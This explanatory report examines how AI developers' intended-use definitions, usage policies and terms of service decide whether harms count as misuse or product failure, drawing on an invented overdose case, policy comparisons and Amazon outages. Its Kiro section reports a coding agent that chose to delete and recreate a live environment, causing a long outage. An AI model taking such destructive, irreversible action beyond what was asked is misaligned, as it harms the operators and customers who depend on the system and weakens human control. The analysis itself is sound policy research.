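# Intended-use definitions and how AI failures come to be counted as misuse

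## What is an intended-use definition, and why does it matter after a failure?

An intended-use definition is a developer's statement of what its product is for and what conditions apply to that use. Manufacturers of medicines, toys and power tools have long written such statements. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) write them too, and spread them across contracts, policy pages, technical reports and advertisements. The statements start to matter when something goes wrong, because whoever records the harm has to decide whether the product failed or somebody used it wrongly, and the obvious standard is the developer's own statement.

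In an invented case, a parent with a feverish child asks a general-purpose chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give. The chatbot confuses two strengths of the syrup and answers with a dose several times too high. The parent gives it, and the child spends two nights in hospital. In its terms of service, which the parent accepted but never read, the developer had told users not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice.

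A safety engineer could file this as a product failure, because the parent asked a plain question and got a false answer. The developer's lawyer could file it as misuse, because the parent relied on the answer in a way the terms ruled out. The hospital may well record a dosing mistake at home and never mention software, in which case nobody records an AI incident. All three have the facts right. Real disputes look much like this. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (July 2026) describes a suit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a license and failing to safeguard people who seek health advice.

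### The terms and the documents

The intended use of a product is the use its developer says it is for, within the conditions set by the developer's published rules and instructions. Use outside those conditions is misuse, whether the user was malicious, careless or desperate. Foreseeable misuse is misuse that a developer could reasonably expect from ordinary human behaviour or from what it already knows, though EU law defines the term more narrowly. Device regulators use the term "use error" for a user's action or omission that leads to an unintended result, whether or not the design caused it. A safeguard failure occurs when a developer's measure to stop a forbidden use does not stop it. An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm.

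An intended-use definition can appear in several documents, which bind people to different degrees. The terms of service are a contract. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists forbidden and conditionally allowed uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, explains that developers make these lists binding by writing them into the terms or into a model's licence, and can then limit or ban the accounts of people who break them. A model card is a short public record of how a model performs and what it suits. A system card is longer and covers a developer's tests, known risks and safeguards. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so a use that a card lists as out of scope does not have the same standing as a prohibited one. Medical devices and some other regulated products come with instructions for use. Marketing can also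 define intended use, and most people learn what a product is for from it.

These documents can be inconsistent with each other. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), a launch page for a health section inside ChatGPT, describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The same page offers help with understanding recent test results and reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT questions about health and wellness. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* adds that the marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. A careful enough reading of "treatment" can reconcile these statements, but a parent looking for help at two in the morning is unlikely to read it that closely.

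### Three jobs for one definition

An intended-use definition can legitimately set the terms of a contract, specify the conditions under which a safety claim holds, or determine which laws apply.

The simplest form of intended-use definition is a contract. A firm that lets millions of people ask its system anything cannot promise that every answer will suit every purpose, so it has to say what it promises and what the user takes responsibility for. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users agree not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and to use it at their "sole risk". Users do bear responsibility for what they do with a tool, and a contract is an ordinary place to write that down. But the contract is one-sided because, as Klyman observes, developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use.

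Safety claims also need a definition, because nobody can test whether a thing is safe in the abstract. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For the same purpose, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the operational design domain from automated driving. This is a description of the specific conditions under which a system should behave properly. Khlaaf argues that without one, assessing the safety of general-purpose models is intractable, because they have too many possible applications and therefore too many risks. For the invented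 chatbot, somebody can check the claim that it "gives correct doses of common over-the-counter medicines when the user states the product's strength", but not the claim that it is "safe for health questions".

How far a law applies can also depend on what a product is for. In the United States, an article's intended use determines how far the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it, according to the National Law Review. This is sensible because the same software may be a toy or a medical device depending on what the seller offers it for, and a regulator cannot police every object for everything a buyer might do with it. But the seller's label or disclaimer is only one piece of evidence of intended use. The federal device rule, in the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labeling. Regulators may infer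 that intent from advertising, the product's design, or the circumstances of its distribution, including the seller's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that is neither labeled nor advertised. However, a firm's knowledge that health care providers use an authorized device for something new does not by itself establish that the firm intends that use.

A definition written for one of these purposes causes problems when people use it for another. Broad exclusions in a contract help the firm by reducing what it has promised. In a safety claim, every exclusion makes the claim less useful because it shrinks what the claim covers. If most people use a product outside the test conditions, the claim may be true and still tell the public very little. Khlaaf warns of a related mistake, in which AI developers treat a system that meets its intent as safe. Safety engineers look at the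 harm a system may do to others, which may occur even when the system meets its specification exactly.

The "out-of-scope" field on model cards has changed in this way. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the cards and based this field on warning labels on food and toys. One of its examples warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is information about what the model does badly. The paper also let developers define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they wished. In a more recent template, from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), the same field is meant to include "potential misuse cases", so it now covers both weaknesses of the product and offences by the user. The developers of Falcon-180B, an openly released language model, went further. According to *Documenting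 Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), they listed as out of scope any production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". This is sensible advice, but it is nearly circular as a test to apply after a harm, because the harm itself suggests that the assessment was inadequate.

Contract language also appears in safety testing. Klyman quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, an older model, which defines an "unsafe" prompt as one that violates the company's acceptable use policy. The definition does little harm there because it is used to test whether the model refuses harmless requests. If it were applied to safety in general, the overdose would not count as a safety failure whenever the policy allowed the parent's question.

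An intended-use definition can also reduce the number of failure reports a developer receives. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a "scope" entry on model cards that lists known issues the producer has no intent or ability to fix, so that people check it before they report a hazard. This would spare maintainers many pointless reports, but it would also leave no record of how often the excluded hazards occur.

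### From event to count

Classifying a harm takes four steps: someone notices an event, compares it with the stated conditions, labels it, and either counts it or leaves it out. The result can change at any step.

Noticing a failure can be harder than it sounds. In the invented case, it depends on a doctor asking where the parent got the number. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled three public databases into 9,001 AI incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. They caution that such databases rely on media coverage and miss whatever nobody reports. They follow the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in defining an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly do so. They exclude hazards, so the same wrong answer would not appear in their data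 if the parent had checked the bottle and ignored the chatbot.

Whether a use is labeled misuse could depend on which text it is compared with, and on that text's date. OpenAI's usage policy once barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* points out that the product went on answering such questions as before. The version in force since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), applies the ban to people "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. A parent asking about a sick child arguably broke the older rule and does not seem to break the newer one, although the terms of use still warn against relying on the answer.

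Allmendinger and colleagues have published their labelling instructions. Their coders, two language models whose work humans checked on samples, first state in one clause what the provider (the firm that puts the system on the market) presents as the system's purpose. Then they mark the harm as within purpose, misuse or unclear. They are meant to judge the use, not whether the system worked, and harm from a system's errors counts as within purpose if the system was being used for what it is evidently for. The overdose is probably within purpose by that rule, because a chatbot is evidently for answering questions. A coder who gave the provider's disclaimer more weight would mark it as misuse by the user. Coders face the same choice in a separate label for the type of risk. "False or misleading information" attributes the problem to the answer, and "overreliance and unsafe use" attributes it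 to the person who trusted the answer. The coder may pick only one, and the rules for close calls favour the first.

The last step is counting the labelled failures. Allmendinger and colleagues keep misuse in their data and label it, so anyone can count with or without it. A developer that reports only failures within the stated conditions leaves out the overdose, which also distorts the rate of harm. That rate is the number of harms divided by exposure, the amount of use measured in sessions, users or miles. If the parent's session stays in the exposure but the child's injury is left out of the count, the rate falls even though nobody is safer.

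A use can fall outside the stated conditions and still be foreseeable, and the two findings rest on different evidence. The first requires only comparing the event with the text that sets the conditions. To judge foreseeability, one has to ask what the developer knew and what people ordinarily do, and look at usage logs, complaints and earlier incidents. The figure of 230 million weekly users with health questions is evidence of this kind, and it comes from OpenAI's own analysis of conversations. A developer with that figure can hardly be surprised that some people act on the answers, whatever the terms say. Allmendinger and colleagues tell their coders not to judge foreseeability because it is a legal question. That instruction is reasonable, but it means the label "misuse" covers both conduct that any developer would expect and conduct that nobody would have predicted.

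### Accident, misuse and structure

The word "misuse" comes from an older discussion of AI risk, and its meaning there does not quite fit this subject. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the division of risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, as with faked video for political disruption. Accidents were harms from systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. The division is useful because the remedies differ, and it is still current. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), misuse can occur while a system does just what its user asks, so safeguards have to address the purpose of the use as well as the system's ability to carry it out. According to the same paper, misuse and a system's departure from its intended goals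 can also occur together.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining how incentives and competition made the harm likely. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, which the word "accident" describes accurately but does little to explain. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the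 unit.

A two-way split also limits the explanation of the overdose to either the chatbot's error or the parent's trust in its answer. It leaves out why the product gave a dose without first asking for the strength on the bottle, and whether the developer worried that a more cautious chatbot would lose users to a rival.

The split also hides a change in what "misuse" means. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, and accident as one that those in power did not want and that came about through error, though Grace doubts that the categories help much with specific scenarios. The overdose is an accident by these definitions, since the parent wanted a well child, but it is misuse under the terms of service. Anyone who treats the contractual label as a moral judgment puts a frightened parent in the same class as a fraudster.

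Negligence has no settled place in the scheme either. In the comments on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on existential risk from AI, one commenter placed negligent but unintended harms between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, held that "accident" does carry blame for products already on the market, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still ask why Boeing had not dealt with the problem. But a chatbot developer whose terms rule out reliance can accuse the parent of misuse, an accusation nobody could make against the 737 MAX passengers.

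## What do developers' policies and terms forbid, and on whom do they put the risk?

Whether a developer can accuse the parent of misuse depends on how it worded its rules. The largest developers all forbid fraud and other crimes. They differ much more over what an ordinary user may do with an ordinary answer, and over who has to check that answer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, eight days before OpenAI's current rules, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in a tracker of online terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of the contract with each individual user. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and dates from December 17, 2024. Microsoft (2025) puts the rules for its consumer chatbot, Copilot, into terms of use that took effect on October 24, 2025. The table compares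 a few words from each.

| Kind of clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purposes | "weapons development, procurement, or use" | "Illegally acquire, sell, or transfer weapons" | "Spam, phishing, or malware" | "impersonate, defraud, or deceive others" |
| Self-harm | "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation" | "soliciting methods" | "Facilitates self-harm" | "Don't use Copilot to harm yourself or others" |
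| High-stakes use | "without human review" | "Qualified human-in-the-loop" | "without human supervision in high-risk domains" | Personal use only |
| Getting round safeguards | "circumventing our safeguards" | "jailbreaking or prompt injection" | "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" | "prompt-based manipulation" |
| Relying on answers | "sole risk" (in the terms of use) | None in the usage policy | None in the prohibited use policy | "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" |

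Age limits are mostly in the terms of service. Microsoft asks that Copilot users be "usually at least 13", or 18 in some countries, and may switch off features for anyone under 18. The March 2023 version of Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* required users to be 18. OpenAI's usage policy also has rules about minors, but most of them restrict what other people do. For example, they forbid using its tools to expose a child to graphic self-harm content or to promote unhealthy dieting to a child.

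### How the clauses assign fault

A user who breaks a ban on making weapons is a wrongdoer, because breaking it requires a purpose that most people would condemn without having read any policy. If the model helped, a safeguard also failed, and a record of the event can include both the user's wrongdoing and the safeguard's failure.

Human-review clauses require a person to check the model's output. OpenAI's clause covers automated actions that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas such as housing, employment and migration. Anthropic's much more detailed clause requires a qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation to review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. Whoever delivers the recommendation must disclose that AI produced it. An insurer may let the model approve and pay a claim without that review, but not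 refuse one. If a model controls machinery, the equipment must enforce limits on speed, force or dose independently of the model, and must stop or hold a safe state if the connection drops.

A safety engineer would write similar conditions, since a wrong output is less likely to hurt anybody when they are met. The conditions also determine in advance who is responsible for an error. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what goes out, and the policy assigns no matching responsibility to Anthropic.

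The review condition is poorly suited to members of the public. Anthropic's list of high-risk medical recommendations includes the dose of a medicine, so a clinic whose app answered the parent's question would need a qualified reviewer. But the policy makes users responsible for the review, and if the parent asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, the parent would be the only user. Read literally, the policy might require the parent to find a qualified person to check the answer. A more natural reading is that the rule covers people who advise others, in which case nobody would be required to check it.

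Bans on getting round safeguards are easy to defend when a fraudster spends an evening tricking a model. They are harder to apply to somebody who gets a refusal, rephrases the question and gets an answer. Anthropic's clause covers only intentional bypassing, and the policy adds that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. OpenAI's clause is three words long and says nothing about intent. (OpenAI has invoked a clause of this kind in its defence in the Raine case, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.)

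These bans can also apply to people who look for failures. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block) without prior authorization. An outside researcher who demonstrates that a safeguard does not work may therefore breach the developer's terms by doing so. In 2024, Klyman cited a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter against disproportionate enforcement. A developer can authorize research case by case, but it then chooses who may test its models.

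If the terms forbid relying on the output, nearly every injury from a false answer involves a breach by a user, because a false answer does most of its harm when somebody believes it and acts on it. If a product gave twice as many false answers, there would be more breaches, and anyone who sorted the injuries by the terms alone would count more careless users and no product failures.

Microsoft puts "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" among its disclosures and warnings, not in the code of conduct that lists what users must not do. Microsoft seems unlikely to suspend an account because its owner believed Copilot. The sentence is a sensible warning, but after a harm somebody can quote it as a rule that the user broke. The terms also tell users to check information before they act on it, which is more useful to the parent, who could have looked at the bottle.

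### Self-harm clauses

Bans on self-harm content have the most awkward wording, because the person who breaks the rule may also be the person in danger. OpenAI forbids "promotion or facilitation", which fits somebody who runs a pro-suicide forum better than a person in despair. Anthropic's clause starts with similar verbs but gives "soliciting methods" as an example, so it covers the person who asks. Its clause on eating disorders also covers "requesting methods for restriction, purging, or compensatory exercise". Google forbids generating or distributing content that facilitates self-harm, which arguably covers anyone whose prompt produces it. Microsoft forbids using Copilot "to harm yourself", a rule that only the person in danger can break.

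These clauses do more than protect the developer. Klyman describes how developers use their policies to shape their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model from 2023, describes filtering out training data that violated its usage policies and training the model to refuse certain requests. Meta's report on Llama 2 lists self-harm and eating disorders among the risks its training was meant to reduce. A developer that left self-harm out of its policy might well end up with a model that answers requests about it.

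A developer can put its rules for the model and its rules for users in separate documents, and Klyman calls the first a model behaviour policy. A rule that the model must not supply suicide methods protects a suicidal user, while a rule that users must not ask for them protects that user very little and lets the developer cite the user's breach afterwards. Klyman argues that holding users responsible may be viable for people who maliciously spread such content, but not for vulnerable people who turn to a model for help. A developer could keep the model's refusal and the ban on promoting suicide, but stop treating a request for methods as a breach.

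### Who else carries the risk

Some clauses go further and make the user responsible for the developer's losses, or for what software does. Copilot users agree to indemnify Microsoft, which means covering its losses and legal fees, for claims relating to their use. If a relative sued Microsoft over the child's overdose, the terms as written would make the parent cover Microsoft's costs. Klyman quotes a similar promise in the licences for Llama, Meta's family of openly released models.

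The rules for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, also place responsibility on the user. Copilot users are "solely responsible" for the actions they ask it to take and for the results. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its policy, including when those agents act through a browser. *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions* reports that human users of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, are solely responsible for their agents' acts and omissions. Holding users responsible is reasonable when they gave a harmful order, but less so when the agent carried out an ordinary order badly, since the user could neither test the agent nor see how it would go about the task.

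Businesses that build on a model also take on risk. OpenAI's *Service terms* make people who build custom versions of ChatGPT solely responsible, as between them and OpenAI, for output based on their instructions and settings. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta has customers of its programming interface acknowledge that outputs may be "inaccurate or inappropriate for your intended use cases". The word "your" leaves the customer to define the intended use and to find out whether the model suits it. Customers can also be bound by the rules of a firm they have no direct contract with. Businesses that use the Grok models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through Microsoft's Foundry service must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI can enforce it against them.

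Anthropic counts the end users of other firms' products built on Claude as users under its policy. It requires those firms to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but they need not identify Anthropic or Claude. A person talking to a shop's assistant could therefore be subject to the policy and have no way of learning whose it is.

### The terms beside the marketing

Microsoft's terms for Copilot contain the most obvious mismatch. They open by welcoming the reader to "your personal AI companion" but later describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". An early version of Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, from when people still joined a waitlist for the chatbot, already described the service as for entertainment. It also told people not to use the service "for advice of any kind", a stricter rule than the later one, which mentions only "important advice".

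The "entertainment purposes only" line in Copilot's terms drew ridicule in the spring of 2026. Microsoft answered that Copilot is meant for all use cases, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026). ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, whose title quotes Microsoft's reply, reports that the company accepted the terms needed updating. TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'* reports that Microsoft regarded the line as a legacy disclaimer and planned to change it.

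Whether it has done so is unconfirmed. Microsoft (2026) published a summary of changes to its general services agreement, in force since September 30, 2026. The summary mentions a renamed Copilot section and a clearer account of which Copilot versions the agreement covers. It does not mention the entertainment line, but that line belongs to the separate Copilot terms, so the omission proves little either way. In November 2026, Microsoft's Copilot sign-in page advertised "AI built to help you get things done".

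Windows Latest acknowledges that AI companies are normally careful in their terms, and most of that caution is compatible with advertising. A firm can honestly sell a tool that helps people get things done while warning them that it makes mistakes, but it cannot very well sell the same tool for work and define it as entertainment. In April 2026, anyone who classified Copilot's failures by the entertainment clause in its terms would have had to count a wrong tax deadline or a wrong dose as outside the intended use, even though Microsoft was then telling journalists that the clause was out of date. Under EU law, promotional material is part of what defines a product's intended purpose, so the advertising would count there too.

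The word "companion" raises a different problem. A firm that offers companionship can expect lonely and distressed users, some of whom will talk about hurting themselves. Few kinds of misuse are easier to foresee. The Copilot terms describe the product as a companion and, a few paragraphs later, prohibit people from using it to harm themselves.

The gap on OpenAI's launch page for ChatGPT Health is narrower. Finance shows how a firm can close such a gap. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists separate terms for ChatGPT for Financial Services, and its usage policies require human review of high-stakes automated actions in "financial activities and credit". The product and the requirement are compatible because a bank employs people who can do the review, whereas a patient reading blood results at home usually has no such staff.

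### Klyman's 2024 survey

Klyman's survey of acceptable use policies covers the industry in April 2024, before most of the current texts appeared. It sampled 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Nineteen had their headquarters in the United States, two were international research groups, and the rest were based in Canada, China, Europe, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Twelve openly released the weights of their main model, the numbers needed to run it on one's own machines.

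Klyman read developers' binding rules line by line, whether they were in the terms of service, the model licence or a separate policy, and listed 127 distinct forbidden uses. Klyman then reread the rules and made a grid of which developers named each use, counting a match only where the wording was nearly identical.

The number of forbidden uses each developer named varied widely. Anthropic named 69, OpenAI 46, the search company Perplexity 12, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, 6. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, medical advice in 8, weapons in 7, and content related to eating disorders in 4. Misinformation came up more often than child sexual abuse material, which Klyman took as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to estimates of harm. However, all 30 policies forbade illegal content,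 so a developer that never mentioned a particular crime had still banned it, and Klyman warns that the strength of a policy does not depend only on the length of its list.

Klyman mainly argues that such policies shift responsibility, and liability, from the firms that make and distribute a technology to the people who use it. The texts in the sample support this as a description of what the clauses do. The claim that developers choose which uses to forbid largely because they need to reduce their own risks is plausible but harder to show from the wording alone. Klyman also points out that one person may use several models a day, each under different rules, and expects "accidental misuse" to follow. Those users would be in breach mainly because nobody could keep track of all the rules.

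OpenAI and Anthropic now both name eating disorders in their policies, though neither was among the four developers that did so in 2024. Some bans have come from legislation. Meta, for instance, has copied six prohibitions from the EU AI Act into its worldwide policy, including bans on social scoring and predictive policing, according to Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*. Policies now restrict what a model may do as well as what it may say, as in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which dealt with cybersecurity and agents. Commercial clauses have also grown, and a whole section of OpenAI's policy now forbids customers to train rival models on its outputs.

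An older change may matter more than any of these. Until October 2022, according to OpenAI's public changelog, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve an application before they released it. OpenAI dropped the wait that month and the requirement to register applications in November, and from then on relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Reviewing every application would hardly have been possible at the scale ChatGPT soon reached. But replacing approval with a published list and monitoring makes compliance the customer's job, and a firm can more easily call a use unexpected if it didn't approve that use in advance. OpenAI still requires approval where it thinks the stakes justify it. Its November 2026 policy requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that resell direct access to its models.

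### What the policies achieve

The best reply to Klyman, much of which comes from Klyman's own paper, is that developers can use these policies to do things nobody else is in a position to do. Corporate customers worry about legal risk and will probably comply even when the developer cannot monitor them. Most individual users have no interest in forbidden content, and a clear rule may help them avoid it. A developer that wants to ban a fraudster needs a term to cite, since otherwise the ban looks arbitrary. The policies also guide how models are trained, which protects people who never read them.

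A usage policy can also restrain a customer far more powerful than the developer that wrote it. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has been fighting the designation in court since. A firm that wanted its usage policy only for protection against lawsuits would hardly have risked that designation. Large customers still have options that the public lacks. Anthropic may write special use restrictions into contracts with governments, and OpenAI grants exceptions to selected partners, while individual users, as Klyman notes, cannot negotiate.

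All of these benefits come from forbidden purposes, review conditions and bans on abuse. Clauses against relying on answers help much less. They tell users about a limit of the product, but Klyman doubts that policies change the average individual's behaviour, and a warning inside a contract reaches few of the people it is meant for. A notice next to the answer when the parent asks about a dose would inform more people and need not put any of them in breach.

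There is little public evidence of how developers enforce their policies. Klyman drew on transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten disclosed some general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they explained their decisions. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman concluded that without information about enforcement, outsiders could not tell whether the policies limited dangerous uses.

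The developers now describe their methods more fully. Google uses a mix of automated systems and human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Its *Abuse monitoring* page explains that software scans outside developers' use of its Gemini models and that people check projects that keep looking suspicious. Anthropic can warn users, slow or limit their access, or end it. OpenAI offers an appeal. Judging whether these policies prevent harm would also require knowing how many accounts a developer acted against, under which clause, how often it was wrong, and how much forbidden use it missed. The last figure is the hardest to get, because a developer can count only the violations it detects.

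## How do companies explain failures as misuse or user error?

When a failure becomes public, the company usually has to explain it before anyone outside has seen the logs. Its explanation tends to take one of four forms: the user broke the terms, somebody chose the wrong setting, an operator made a mistake, or the use was unusual. Any of these can be true even when the product also performed badly. Most accidents have several causes, and the company chooses which one to name first.

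### The Kiro outage

Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, writes software and can run commands on its user's behalf. Amazon sells it by subscription and also uses it internally, including at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, went down in one region in mainland China.

In February 2026, the Financial Times first reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Engineers had let the coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the live set-up that the service ran on. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them,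 and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied with a blog post that blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The post said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", so this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

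Some of the dispute was about basic facts. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement was partly about which division it belonged to. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a live environment. The account of what Kiro did therefore rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources, though Amazon has had the chance to contradict it and has argued about permissions instead.

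Incident trackers did not adopt Amazon's label. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classifies the event as an AI incident caused by a malfunction. An AI system wrote that entry, and its description of Kiro's changes as "unauthorized" is hard to reconcile with the agent having too many permissions. The AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) reproduces a developer's blog post under a more cautious incident title, which describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated".

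### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action", and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

This is right as a claim about access. Any person or program with that role could have deleted the environment, and a correct role would have stopped them all. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access to a live system without peer review, "AI or not". The coincidence is also more plausible than it sounds. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro. If most engineers use an agent every week, agents will be in use around the time of many outages that they did not cause.

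But the permissions only made the deletion possible; they didn't cause it. An ordinary script deletes an environment because somebody wrote an instruction to do so. A person may delete one by mistake, usually by typing the right command in the wrong place. In the Financial Times' account, the engineers asked for some changes, and the agent itself chose to make them by deleting the environment.

AWS could test Amazon's argument by giving twenty of its engineers the same fault to fix and the same role, with its excessive permissions. If most of them made a small repair and left the environment standing, the agent's judgment was a large part of the cause. If half of them rebuilt the environment from scratch, as engineers often do with test systems, Amazon would have a good case. Amazon's statement includes no such comparison. Amazon did tell the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes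 were more common with AI tools, but that claim would be more convincing with figures for errors per change, made by hand and by agent.

Amazon's claim about manual action also depends on whether an engineer making the change by hand would have needed the second approval that Kiro did not. If so, a colleague would have had to sign off on the manual change, and the outcomes would probably have differed. If the misconfigured role removed this check for everybody, Amazon's claim holds. The public accounts do not establish which was the case.

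Amazon also defended Kiro by pointing to its default setting. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS says that users configure what Kiro may do and that by default it "requests authorization before taking any action". But Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default autonomous mode in which the agent can edit code and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". According to another page of Kiro's documentation, the agent asks before running any command that the user has not put on a trusted list. According to a third, it can read files without asking. These pages are more or less consistent with each other, but not with AWS's words "any action". They may also describe a later version than the one in use in December, so they don't show how the engineer's copy was set.

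The third page, in Kiro's security guidance, is also relevant to foreseeability because it shows that Amazon knows a vague, harmless request can lead the agent to do something destructive. Amazon warns that a request to "optimize my EC2 instances" (virtual servers rented from AWS) might shut down running servers, and advises against approving everything automatically in live systems. In the same passage, Amazon tells users, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro."

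The user in the December incident was an Amazon employee. Amazon had built and deployed the agent, assigned the permissions and set the target for using it, so "user error" moved the fault from one part of Amazon to another. If an outside customer had lost a service in the same way, the same explanation would have placed the fault outside the company. "User error, not AI" also rules out in advance that the design played a part, a possibility that the device regulators' term "use error" would have left open.

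Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live production systems. The Decoder finds that these measures fit poorly with the claim of simple user error. That criticism is only partly fair. Companies often improve their systems after human mistakes, and if outsiders treat every new safeguard as an admission of fault, companies will add fewer of them. Still, AWS could fix a misconfigured role by correcting it, and it evidently thought it also needed the second person's judgment that peer review adds.

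Kiro's own developers now give an agent much narrower permissions. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro's servers uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, and an engineer decides what to do with its diagnosis. It is unclear whether the December outage influenced this design, but read-only access means that a bad decision by the agent wastes someone's time instead of taking down a service, as it could with an operator's permissions.

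### Bad advice from an old wiki

Weeks later, in March 2026, Amazon's retail website suffered four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays Financial Times and CNBC reports on the company's internal documents. The first draft of a document for a review meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The senior vice president in charge wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

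Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

By Amazon's own account, an AI tool gave wrong advice, an engineer acted on it, and an outage followed. Yet in the same statement, Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI". The engineer, like the parent with the paracetamol syrup, trusted a wrong answer. Amazon's position has some merit, because a colleague who had read the old wiki might have given the same advice, and updating the wiki would have helped in either case. But if trusting a wrong answer always counts as the user's error, a tool whose job is to give advice can hardly ever be said to fail.

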